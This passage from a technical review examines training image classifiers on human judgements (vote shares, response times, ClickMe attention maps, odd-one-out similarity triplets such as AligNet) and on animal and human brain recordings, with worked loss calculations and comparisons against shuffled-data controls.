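| With the earlier penalty | 28.7 ± 6.9 | 24.0 ± 3.0 |
| With the exit loss | 36.5 ± 0.4 | 54.2 ± 0.5 |

The improvement on unknown categories is far too large to be noise. On known categories, the difference is uncertain because the networks trained with cross-entropy varied so much between runs. Huang and colleagues also compared their method with eight others, but those are weak baselines, because none named more than 2% of the known pictures correctly. They think the main cause of this low accuracy was the small number of training pictures per category.

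The earlier penalty used the same kind of human data and achieved little, so response times alone cannot explain the success of the exit loss. Much of the benefit may come from spreading pictures across the five exits, which random targets would also do. The printed formula again has no usable gradient, because exit numbers change only in whole steps.

### Response times and ordinary regularisers

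A regulariser is an addition to training that keeps a network from fitting its training pictures too closely. Scheirer and colleagues describe their human-based penalties as a way to regularise a classifier. To test whether response times do more than regularise, researchers could shuffle the times between pictures and train again. If the gain remained, it would not depend on the link between each picture and its difficulty. None of these studies reports training with shuffled or random times in its main text, although some work on brain recordings does include shuffled-data controls.

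The nearest substitute is a comparison by Dulay and Scheirer (2022), in *Using Human Perception to Regularize Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned networks on 293 ImageNet categories with several regularisers, including an L1 penalty, which discourages large values, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Their response-time version multiplies a penalty such as L1 by a number that is larger when the network gets a picture wrong that people classify quickly and easily. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

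| Regulariser | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| L1 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| L1 and dropout | 73 | 74 | 79 |
| Response times | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| Response times and dropout | 75 | 68 | 80 |

For each network, the best result with response times is only one or two points above the best without them. The standard errors are mostly between 2 and 5 points, so these differences could easily be chance. The multiplier also changes the overall strength of the penalty, so a stronger L1 penalty without human data might have done as well. In another test, networks fine-tuned on timed handwriting did worse on photographs than networks without that step.

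There is also reason to expect little from training on response times. A response time is one number per picture, so unlike human vote shares, it doesn't show whether a hard-to-recognise cat looks like a dog or a fox. Networks may even learn which pictures are hard without training on response times, since those trained on human similarity judgements tend to be less certain on pictures where people are slower.

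The Weber–Fechner loss uses a law of perception but no human data. The law states that perceived strength grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. Kausik (2022), in *Psychophysical Machine Learning*, treats a network's probability for the correct category as the sensation, and weakens the stimulus by adding noise to the picture. Kausik estimates the law's constant, which experimenters normally measure in people, from how much the noise changes the network's own probabilities. The resulting term is close to ordinary cross-entropy on the noisy copy, weighted by the network's confidence about the clean picture. It slightly reduced errors on handwritten digits and Japanese characters. For a simple network on the digits, adding the noisy copies to ordinary training made no measurable difference, so the noise alone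 doesn't explain that gain. These lower error rates aren't evidence that the network perceives more as people do.

### Collecting maps of important regions

ClickMe is an online game in which a person selects the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising the object. The selected parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network has to recognise the object from them as quickly as possible. Players' selections are used to make a map of each photograph, which gives the probability that players select each pixel. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) describes the collection of nearly half a million such maps. In tests of rapid recognition, the regions people had chosen were more useful than regions that merely stand out visually. Training a network's attention module on the maps raised its accuracy on ImageNet.

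Players tend to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. Their choices agree fairly well with one another. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports a rank correlation of 0.66 between the average maps of two random halves of the players. However, players may learn which parts their network partner needs and choose those. Fel and colleagues also used 200 maps from Clicktionary, an earlier version of the game that avoids this problem because both players are people.

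To get a comparable map from a network, they calculated its gradient, which shows for each pixel how much a slight change to it would change the network's output. They scored alignment as the average rank correlation between network and human maps, divided by 0.66. Among 84 networks, the best aligned scored only 38%, and the most accurate scored 22%. *Sparks of Explainability* also reports this trade-off between accuracy and alignment. The average of all the human maps, which is mostly a blob in the middle of the picture, matched individual human maps at least as well as half of the networks did.

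### The neural harmonizer

The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues adds the mismatch between the two maps to the training loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ_i ‖N(P_i(g))⁺ − N(P_i(h))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ_k θ_k²

g is the network's gradient map and h is the human map. P_i produces versions of a map at several scales, each blurrier and smaller than the last, because human clicks are not accurate to the pixel. N rescales each version to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. The double bars denote the distance between the two results. The last term is an ordinary regulariser on the network's weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the influence of the added terms.

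For example, a photograph of a dog might be divided into four regions: face, body, grass and sky. If the human map is (8, 4, 0, 0) and the network's is (0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1), the network relies mostly on the grass. After rescaling and removing negative values, the human map is (1.51, 0.30, 0, 0) and the network's is (0, 0, 1.73, 0), so the distance between them is 2.32. If the network's original map were (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0), the distance would be zero, even though its values are a tenth of the human ones.

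Fel and colleagues trained four networks in this way on all of ImageNet, using cross-entropy alone for photographs without a human map. On photographs outside the training set, the alignment of a vision transformer (ViT) rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, also improved on both measures, but the accuracy of the fourth network, EfficientNetB0, hardly changed.

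The human maps may not account for all of the gain in accuracy. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG16 and ResNet-50 matched their published accuracy when trained with the same settings but without human maps. They mention no such check for the ViT, so part of its 4% gain may come from the other training settings. They also report no training with shuffled maps, or with the same average map for every photograph. A penalty that simply favours the middle of the picture might also improve accuracy, but it could not explain the improvement in alignment, because the average map scores far below 72.6%. The network must have learned something about which regions people choose in particular photographs.

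A separate test suggests that matching gradients to human maps changed how the network recognises objects, not just its gradients. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people greyscale pictures in which only some of the most important pixels were visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. The harmonized ViT's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, although it had not been trained on this task. The test somewhat favours the harmonized network, because the researchers used Clicktionary maps to choose which pixels to reveal. Attention rollout, which estimates how much a transformer draws on each part of the picture, had a correlation with the human maps of 0.39 before harmonizing and 0.38 after. Fel and colleagues conclude that the method changes how the network combines visual information, not where it directs attention.

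### What location can add

Location maps are more likely than response times to do more than regularise a network, because they contain information that labels lack. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, people playing ClickMe would still mark the cow, so the harmonizer would penalise a network for relying on the grass. This should help the network recognise a cow on a beach, but Fel and colleagues did not test harmonized networks under distribution shift or on corrupted or adversarial images.

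The maps are less informative about other shortcuts. A cat's fur lies inside its outline, so a network that relies on the fur's texture and one that relies on the cat's shape could produce similar maps. The harmonizer might therefore do little to reduce texture bias.

The harmonizer also does not guarantee adversarial robustness. An attack that changes every pixel slightly has more effect when the total size of the gradients is larger, but the penalty does not depend on that size because the harmonizer rescales the maps. If every gradient doubled, the penalty would stay the same, but a small attack would move the network's output about twice as far. The penalty also treats all below-average gradients as zero, so an attacker can still exploit thousands of weak ones in the background. Limiting the size of the gradients would address this more directly and would require no human maps.

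## Training on human judgements of similarity

Vote shares, response times and region maps each describe a single photograph. In odd-one-out tasks, people compare three photographs, so their choices can show that they see cats as more like dogs than like trucks, even if every photograph is sharp.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that the usual loss does not directly favour putting tabby cats nearer to other cats than to raccoons. Training on similarity judgements is meant to bring a network's arrangement of categories closer to the human one.

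### From a choice to a loss

Suppose a network describes each picture with only two numbers, one for green, scaly texture and one for being an animal. A lizard is (2, 1), a fern is (2, 0) and a dog is (0, 1). The dot products give a similarity of 4 for the lizard and fern, 1 for the lizard and dog, and 0 for the fern and dog. For three pictures i, j and k, the softmax turns the similarities S into the probability that a pair a, b is the most similar:

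p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

The exponentials are 54.6, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The lizard-fern pair has the highest probability, which makes the dog the network's odd one out. If a person picks the fern, the target is the lizard-dog pair, and the cross-entropy is 3.07. The slopes, again the probabilities minus the target, are 0.94 for lizard and fern, −0.95 for lizard and dog, and 0.02 for fern and dog. A training step therefore moves the lizard away from the fern and towards the dog with about equal strength.

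Researchers can lower this loss by changing the network's weights, or by keeping the weights fixed and transforming the network's output. For example, halving the texture number and doubling the animal number turns the three lists into (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The lizard's similarity to the fern falls to 1 and its similarity to the dog rises to 4, so the fern becomes the odd one out and the loss falls to 0.07. A general linear transformation can also replace each number with a weighted sum of all the numbers in its list.

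### Which networks already agree with people

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested a wide range of existing networks on THINGS triplets without training them further. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was barely correlated (0.10) with its agreement with people. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective had similar scores, and the number of weights made no difference. Agreement was higher for networks trained on captioned pictures or on collections larger and more varied than ImageNet.

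Copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different losses also varied considerably in how well they agreed with people. This is stronger evidence against ordinary cross-entropy than the robustness results, where changing the objective made little difference. But part of the effect may concern how easily the information can be extracted from the network, not whether the network has it. When the researchers fitted a linear transformation to human choices, the scores of networks trained with different losses became more similar. The logits matched human choices better than the layer before them in networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but often worse in networks trained with other losses.

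The fitted transformations worked on objects that were not used to fit them. They also improved agreement with two other datasets, in which people had placed similar pictures close together on a screen. The best networks reached 60% to 61.5% on THINGS, where the estimated noise ceiling is about 67%. VICE, a statistical model fitted directly to the human choices, reached 64% but works only for pictures that people have already judged. Networks trained on the captioned collections, which ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, had similar scores, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more pictures would close the gap. The networks represented food and animals well, but not sports equipment or objects associated with royalty.

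### Keeping the fine detail

A transformation that improves agreement with people can make a network worse at other things. In their 2023 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted one to THINGS with only a general penalty on large weights. They then tested the result on few-shot learning, in which a simple classifier learns each category from a handful of labelled pictures, here five. They also tested anomaly detection, which means spotting pictures that don't belong to a given category. These are the average scores for a version of CLIP, in per cent:

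| | Original | Simple transformation | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on THINGS | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The simple transformation lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points. This is probably because THINGS triplets combine objects at random, so most choices depend on broad categories such as animals or tools. A transformation that made all dog breeds indistinguishable would still do almost as well on those triplets. After the simple transformation, only 12% of ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour.

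The gLocal transformation (short for global and local) avoids most of this damage by minimising

L = (1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ ‖W − wI‖²

L_global is the triplet loss and W is the table of weights that defines the transformation. L_local is the cross-entropy between two softmax distributions for each ImageNet picture, computed from its similarities to all the others before and after the transformation, so it rises if a picture's close neighbours change. The last term keeps W near wI, a plain rescaling of the original representation, where w is the average of W's diagonal entries. With these additions, 76% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people barely fell.

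The benefits were largest on tasks that depend on broad categories. One such task, Entity-13, sorts ImageNet pictures into 13 broad categories and tests on kinds of object missing from the training examples. The same CLIP model improved from 65.3% to 71.9% on it. Two versions of CLIP trained on the LAION dataset lost about one point at recognising textures and about half a point on the 100 narrow categories of CIFAR-100. For networks trained only on ImageNet, few-shot accuracy improved on two datasets with broad categories and hardly anywhere else, and anomaly detection did not improve. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a linear transformation can only bring out concepts that the network already represents, and that training on ImageNet may not provide the concepts needed.

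They also ran a kind of control that the work on response times lacked. They replaced every human choice with a different picture from the same triplet and refitted the transformation. The new transformation either left performance unchanged or made it much worse, so the benefit depended on the content of the judgements. Random choices would have been a milder control, because deliberately wrong choices train a network away from human similarity.

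### How AligNet works

Fine-tuning a whole network takes far more pictures than the 1,854 in the THINGS judgements. To address this, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, November 2025) uses one network to imitate human judgements and then trains other networks on those imitated judgements. The method and the resulting dataset are both called AligNet.

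The imitating network, or teacher, is SigLIP-So400m, which learned by matching pictures to captions. The researchers fitted a linear transformation of its representations to THINGS, with a penalty for moving them far from the originals. Their targets were VICE's estimates of how likely people were to keep each pair together, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rather than single choices. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.24% to 61.7%. The researchers put the highest achievable agreement at 66.67%.

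They then applied the teacher to ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar representations. To make a triplet, they drew two pictures at random from one cluster and one from another. They made ten million triplets this way and gave each a soft label by passing the teacher's similarities through a softmax. No person judged these triplets, so all the human information in them comes from THINGS through the teacher.

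Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce the soft labels. The loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs and the student's. If the teacher's similarities are 3, 1 and 0, its probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. A student that gives the pairs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of

0.844 log(0.844/0.5) + 0.114 log(0.114/0.3) + 0.042 log(0.042/0.2) = 0.27

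A further penalty keeps the student's weights close to their starting values, much as gLocal keeps the transformation close to the original representation.

The student models were all vision transformers, but some had previously been trained on images with ImageNet labels, some on images with captions, and some on images alone.

### Agreement at three levels

To test the students on new human judgements, the researchers collected a dataset called Levels, in which 473 people picked the odd one out from triplets of ImageNet pictures. Each triplet showed three broadly different things, three pictures from one category, or two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's answer counted as correct if it matched the majority.

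Fine-tuning changed scores most on the broad triplets. The five students of the standard size, ViT-B, scored between 36.09% and 57.38% before it and between 65.70% and 68.56% after it. Guessing would give 33%. On triplets from a single category, four of the five improved, and the fifth, DINOv1, stayed at 62.92%, which was already the best score.

Networks trained on labels already did well on triplets that test the boundaries between categories. ViT-L, a larger network trained on ImageNet, scored 93.67% on these triplets before fine-tuning and 94.24% afterwards. But it scored only 35.45% on the broad triplets before fine-tuning, barely better than guessing. This fits the critics' complaint about one-hot labels well, since ViT-L had learned which pictures belong together but very little about how the categories relate.

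The starting scores may exaggerate the problem somewhat. The researchers compared pictures by taking plain dot products of representations from the layer before the logits. In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the logits worked better for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and that dividing each representation by its length usually gave the same or better agreement. Some of the structure that seemed missing may therefore have been present in a form this test did not detect.

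The students also became unsure about the same triplets as people. The researchers measured a student's uncertainty as the entropy of its three probabilities and compared it with people's response times. On broad triplets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before fine-tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards, although the training used no response times.

On broad triplets, people agreed with one another 61.92% of the time, and all the fine-tuned students agreed with people more often than that. However, the two figures measure different things. The human figure compares one person with the majority of the other four, whereas the network's score compares it with the majority of all five. For example, if each person has a 70% chance of picking picture A over picture B on every triplet, a network that always picks A matches the majority of five people 84% of the time. One person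 matches the majority of four others only 61% of the time, if a coin decides the ties, because that person often picks B. In this example, human-to-human agreement is 61% but the noise ceiling is 84%, so a network that scored 68% would still have plenty of room for improvement.

The researchers also tested two general-purpose models that accept pictures and text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of 2025, scored 61.3% on broad triplets, which was higher than any student's score before fine-tuning but lower than every student's score afterwards. Models have improved a lot since then, so the leading ones of late 2026 may do better.

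### What the human judgements added

Fine-tuning on AligNet also helped with ordinary tasks. The researchers tested four student models on ten image datasets, training a simple classifier on one labelled example per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases, in one to 2.7 times its earlier level. But the students had also received extra training from a strong teacher model, which might have helped them even without human judgements.

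To separate the two, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* repeats the whole procedure with a teacher not fitted to THINGS. The table shows the percentage agreement with people on the broad triplets.

| Student | Before | Unfitted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| CapPa (writing captions) | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP (matching captions) | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
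| DINOv1 (pictures only) | 52.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 (pictures only) | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |

Agreement rose by 20 points on average, and about 14 of those points depended on the human judgements. For ViT-B, however, the unfitted teacher accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain, probably because SigLIP had already learned from captions much of what ViT-B lacked.

For classification from one example, by contrast, most of the improvement remained with the unfitted teacher, so it came from the teacher's other knowledge and from the fine-tuning procedure. The fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, usually by a small amount, and the difference was statistically significant. Human similarity judgements therefore seem to improve a classifier's accuracy slightly and its agreement with people much more.

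Students trained on random triplets did considerably worse on one-example classification than students trained on triplets drawn from clusters. Triplets based on ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those from clusters. A developer who already has labels can therefore skip the clustering, and part of AligNet's benefit comes from ordinary information about which pictures belong together.

Fine-tuning students directly on the 4.7 million human choices in THINGS was a poor substitute for AligNet. It almost always reduced one-example accuracy on ImageNet below its starting level, and it led to lower agreement on THINGS than AligNet did, even though THINGS was the training data. The students evidently overfitted, because THINGS has only 1,854 pictures. The number of generated triplets mattered less, since AligNet kept most of its benefit for few-shot learning with a hundredth of the pictures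 or a hundredth of the triplets.

Some students matched human judgements almost as well without the full AligNet procedure. With only a linear transformation fitted to THINGS, the SigLIP student reached 68.2% on the broad triplets, compared with 68.5% for AligNet. ViT-B reached only 41.0% with the linear transformation, compared with 67.7% for AligNet. This supports the earlier suggestion that networks trained on captions already represent most of the relevant concepts, while those trained on ImageNet labels have to learn them.

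The researchers also found 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single category, on which the similarity scores from students of the fitted and unfitted teachers differed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the scores from AligNet, the fitted teacher's student, and at −0.12 with those from the other student. Every participant agreed more with AligNet. But the researchers had told participants to judge meaning and ignore superficial visual features, which favours a student trained on broad similarity. The unfitted teacher's student seemed to separate pictures by features such as colour and style, which are also part of human perception.

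### Judgements of visual detail

Other researchers have trained networks on comparisons between pictures that are much more alike. *DiffSim* (2024) describes NIGHTS ("Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarities") as containing 20,019 triplets, each with a reference picture and two variations on it. People judged which variation was closer to the reference. BAPPS also uses a choice between two candidates, whereas in THINGS and Levels people pick the odd one out of three separate objects.

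Fu and colleagues made the metric DreamSim by fine-tuning existing vision networks on human similarity judgements of this kind. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that Sundaram and colleagues tested these networks in 2024 as a starting point for other tasks. The fine-tuned networks did better than the originals at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object, and segmentation (marking out the region each object occupies). These tasks depend on where things are and exactly how they look, so it makes sense that judgements of visual detail would help.

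Judgements of broad similarity are less suitable for that purpose and can harm performance. The simple transformation fitted to THINGS and direct fine-tuning on THINGS both made networks worse at learning to classify from a few examples, and even gLocal slightly reduced accuracy on textures for some networks. AligNet largely avoids the problem, but it does little for visual detail. On BAPPS, it mostly improved results by less than one percentage point. DINOv1 became slightly worse at judging artificial distortions and slightly better at judging the outputs of image-processing programs. Whether training on similarity helps or harms seems to depend on how well the judgements match the task and whether the method preserves what the network has already learned.

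The similarity between the judged pictures and the test pictures also matters. *Beginning with You* (2025) used NIGHTS judgements at the very start of training a network on pictures and captions, instead of fine-tuning it afterwards. This improved the finished network, most of all on tests whose objects also appear in NIGHTS. This pattern suggests that the network learned something about those particular objects, though it may also have learned a general way of comparing pictures.

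### A re-test in 2026

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, a different team (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) later compared nine AligNet networks with the same networks before fine-tuning. They reduced each network's similarities among 22,248 THINGS pictures to 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for food and another that is high for round objects. Using these dimensions, the original networks matched 48.0% of human odd-one-out choices and the AligNet networks matched 57.9%.

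This 10-point gain is about half the average gain on THINGS in the original work. The two results do not contradict each other, because the networks and measurement methods differed, but the gap suggests that the size of the improvement depends on how researchers read similarities from a network. The human choices also came from THINGS, the source of the teacher's training data, so this part of the re-test is not fully independent.

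Two other measurements did not use human similarity judgements. The AligNet networks were better than the original networks at predicting activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.404, compared with 0.352 for the original networks. Mahner and colleagues also measured universality, or how consistently a network's dimensions reappear in 162 other vision models. It rose in eight of the nine networks, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average. People found the more universal dimensions easier to interpret, so the increase may make the networks easier to understand.

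The re-test did not include students trained from a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgements, so some of the improvement in both measurements may come from SigLIP's training on captions instead. AligNet also treats the similarity of two pictures as fixed, although people's judgements change with context, and it does not represent differences between individuals.

### Which kinds of robustness researchers tested

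The robustness results for AligNet mainly concern distribution shift. The researchers used four datasets from the BREEDS collection, which includes Entity-13. In these tests, a classifier might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. Fine-tuning on AligNet improved every student's accuracy on all four datasets. The teacher network also improved when fine-tuned on its own triplets, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on learning from a stronger network.

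Accuracy also rose for every student on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points. This test uses natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong and people tend to get right. The photographs are often called "adversarial", but nobody altered their pixels to fool a network, so the result is not evidence of adversarial robustness as defined earlier.

Robustness to corrupted images improved less. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points on ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test, and by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The SigLIP students became slightly worse on both. Fine-tuning SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, either left its scores on these tests almost unchanged or lowered them. The researchers acknowledge that AligNet does not help when corruption or artistic style causes the mistake.

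One comparison in the supplement to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* makes the effect on robustness to image corruption look much larger. It lists 72.3% on ImageNet-C for a ViT-B with AligNet and 34.3% for an ordinary ViT-B from a published survey. A gain of 38 points for one student is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 1.8 points over the students' own starting scores, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two research groups trained and tested their networks.

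Neither the AligNet researchers nor Mahner and colleagues tested their student models against adversarial perturbations. There is little reason to expect the training to offer much protection, because the triplet loss compares unaltered images and does not limit how far a small change in pixels can move a representation. Learning from human similarity judgements did not protect DreamSim from such attacks.

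## Training on recordings from the visual cortex

Some researchers train networks on recordings from the visual cortex instead of on behaviour. A recording can contain thousands of numbers for a single picture, whereas a person who picks the odd one out of three pictures gives one of only three possible answers. The researchers also hope that a network whose internal responses resemble a brain's will share the brain's resistance to noise and small perturbations.

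Most of the recordings come from macaques and mice, because measuring individual neurons usually requires surgery. In primates, visual signals first reach the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges and bars. The signals then pass through areas such as V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where responses depend more on which object is present.

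### Comparing a layer with a brain area

The recordings enter training as an auxiliary loss:

L = cross-entropy + α × mismatch

The mismatch measures how much one of the network's layers differs from a brain area in its responses to pictures, and α sets how strongly the mismatch influences training. Cross-entropy requires labelled pictures, but the mismatch is calculated on responses to the pictures that the animals saw, which don't need labels and can come from a different collection.

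Researchers cannot simply subtract the brain's numbers from the layer's, because nobody knows which neuron corresponds to which unit of the network. A similarity matrix avoids this problem. It is a table of how similar the responses to each pair of pictures are, and researchers can make one for the brain and one for the layer. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, penalise the difference for pictures i and j by

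mismatch = (arctanh S_ij(network) − arctanh S_ij(brain))²

where each similarity S lies between −1 and 1. The arctanh function stretches the scale near its ends. If two pictures have a similarity of 0.8 in the brain and 0.2 in the network, the mismatch is (1.10 − 0.20)², or about 0.80. An equally large gap between 0.3 and −0.3 gives only 0.38.

A contrastive loss turns the comparison into a matching problem. Small extra networks convert the layer's response and the brain's response into lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose the layer's list for a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.8 to the brain's list for the same picture, and 0.2 and 0 to the brain's lists for two other pictures. InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, divides these similarities by a constant, here 0.5, and applies the softmax. The correct match gets a probability of 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67, or 0.41. This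 loss is cross-entropy with the brain's response to the dog as the correct category.

### Mouse recordings and noise

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools let them record about 8,000 neurons at once. The mice could run on a treadmill while 5,100 greyscale photographs appeared for half a second each. A neuron's response to the same picture varies a lot, and the mice saw most pictures only once. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the responses, and took the similarities from its predictions.

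They then trained a ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures with the mouse similarities as a second target. At the highest level of random noise, its accuracy was about 50%, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network, and it lost only a little accuracy on clean pictures. Similarities taken from the raw recordings did not give the same boost.

To measure adversarial robustness, the researchers looked for the smallest perturbation to each of 1,000 pictures that would change the network's answer. The table gives the median size of these perturbations, measured as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

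| Training | Median perturbation |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.0025 |
| With similarities from another network | 0.0028 |
| With shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| With mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training, no mouse data | 0.029 |

The mouse data raised the median by about a third, but the median stayed below 1/255, so an attack with the 4/255 limit used on the vote-share networks could still fool this network on at least half of the pictures. Shuffled similarities, which carry no information about what pictures look alike to a mouse, produced more than half of the gain.

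In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) later got the same benefit without mouse data. They found that the mouse similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with a simple similarity computed from the pixels. They replaced the mouse similarities with a target of about 1 for pairs of images with a pixel similarity above 0.8, about −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for all others. Their network withstood random noise and two kinds of attack about as well as the network trained on mouse data, and both networks failed against a third kind. The attackers could not see the network's weights, so the tests were milder than a worst case. Pixel similarities without the thresholds worked less well, so the improvement depended on choosing a suitable target.

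### Shuffled and random recordings

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, had already found something similar with macaques. They used recordings from 392 V1 neurons in three anaesthetised animals, which had been shown 270 natural photographs for a tenth of a second each. Their main network was CORnet-Z, which is small and has four blocks that correspond to successive areas of the visual cortex. They trained it to recognise the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, and for the first 10 of 100 passes through the data they also trained its V1 block to match the monkeys' similarity matrix.

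Accuracy rose modestly but consistently over ten random starting points. The network was also more robust when some of the training labels were wrong. However, applying data from V4 and IT to deeper layers lowered accuracy.

The researchers then tried three substitutes for the V1 data. In one, they shuffled each neuron's responses between pictures, so the values were the same but no longer matched what the monkey saw. The other two were sets of random numbers, one with the same mean and variance as the V1 data and one with a much higher mean. Real recordings gave only slightly higher accuracy than shuffled ones. Random numbers with V1's mean and variance also improved on ordinary training.

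They also checked how sensible the networks' mistakes were by seeing whether the wrong category belonged to the same broad group as the right one. CIFAR-100 sorts its categories into 20 such groups. For example, mouse and hamster are both in the group of small mammals.

| Second training target | Mistakes within the right group |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Real V1 recordings | 23.9% |
| Shuffled V1 recordings | 23.9% |
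| Random, V1's mean and variance | 23.7% |
| Random, higher mean | 22.6% |

The improvement is about one percentage point and is just as large with shuffled recordings, so it cannot come from the monkeys' sense of which pictures are alike.

Federer and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the neural data matter, because random numbers with a higher mean did not help in the same way. A simpler explanation may be that any target would have worked if it kept the pictures distinct. If responses are random with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the similarity between any two pictures is about μ² / (μ² + σ²). With V1's values of 0.495 and 0.582, the similarity is 0.42, so the target keeps all pictures moderately different from one another. With a mean of 5, it is 0.99, so the target gives all pictures almost the same representation in the network, which is a bad start for a classifier. This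 explanation also fits their finding that the V1 target made the layer's responses more varied.

*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Safarani and colleagues in which training on macaque V1 data improved robustness to 9 of 14 types of corruption, and more neural data led to more robustness. But it also cites a 2022 study in which noise with similar statistics worked about as well as V1 recordings.

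### Recordings from later areas

V1 may be the wrong place to look for content that matters, since its responses change with small movements of the picture. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues recorded from inferior temporal cortex (IT) in six macaques and fine-tuned networks to match it while preserving their accuracy. The more closely a network matched IT in animals whose data it had not been trained on, the more its successes and failures on individual pictures resembled people's. Adversarial robustness also increased.

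These gains carried over to pictures of a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training data. That limits the method's usefulness, because a general classifier would need recordings for a very wide range of objects. It also suggests that the networks learned something specific from the recordings, since a generic regulariser should help with unfamiliar objects too.

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, used human brain scans instead of electrode recordings from animals. They trained one network for each of seven visual areas to predict a person's brain responses to photographs. They then trained seven classifiers on 50 ImageNet categories, giving each classifier the predicted responses of one area as a second target. All seven withstood adversarial attacks, including AutoAttack, better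 than an ordinary classifier, and areas later in the visual pathway generally gave more protection. The most effective area also had the cleanest signal, so data quality may explain part of this pattern.

In this study, shuffling removed the benefit. Classifiers were about as vulnerable as an ordinary one when their second target was the predicted response to a different picture, or the output of an untrained network. The result may differ from that of Federer and colleagues partly because the two groups shuffled differently. Federer's shuffled matrix stayed the same throughout training, so a network could learn to reproduce it. Shao's mismatched pictures were drawn at random during training, so a network could do no better than learn the average response, which hardly constrains it. The untrained network is a better control because it gives each picture a fixed target, but its output probably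 contains little information about objects.

Networks trained on responses from later areas rely less on fine detail and more on coarse and medium-sized patterns. In a follow-up study, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave networks the same preferences without brain data, by filtering the training pictures or adding noise to them. This did not improve adversarial robustness, so the preference for coarser patterns is probably a side effect of training on brain responses rather than the reason it improves robustness.

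### Three areas at once

Jain and colleagues tested whether matching V1, V4 and IT together works better than matching one area. They trained CORnet-Z on CIFAR-100 with macaque recordings from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT. They ran each version with the same ten random seeds and tested it on 19 types of corruption, correcting for the number of comparisons. The network is shallow and reached only about 45% accuracy on clean pictures, so the results may not apply to stronger classifiers. They did not test adversarial attacks.

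The researchers compared three alignment losses: InfoNCE, deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) and VICReg. DCCA favours combinations of the network's numbers that rise and fall together with combinations of the brain's numbers from picture to picture. VICReg makes the network's list of numbers for a picture more similar to the brain's list for the same picture, while keeping each number varying between pictures and discouraging different numbers from duplicating one another.

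| Loss, all three areas | Corruptions with a significant gain | Corruptions on which shuffled recordings did worse |
|---|---|---|
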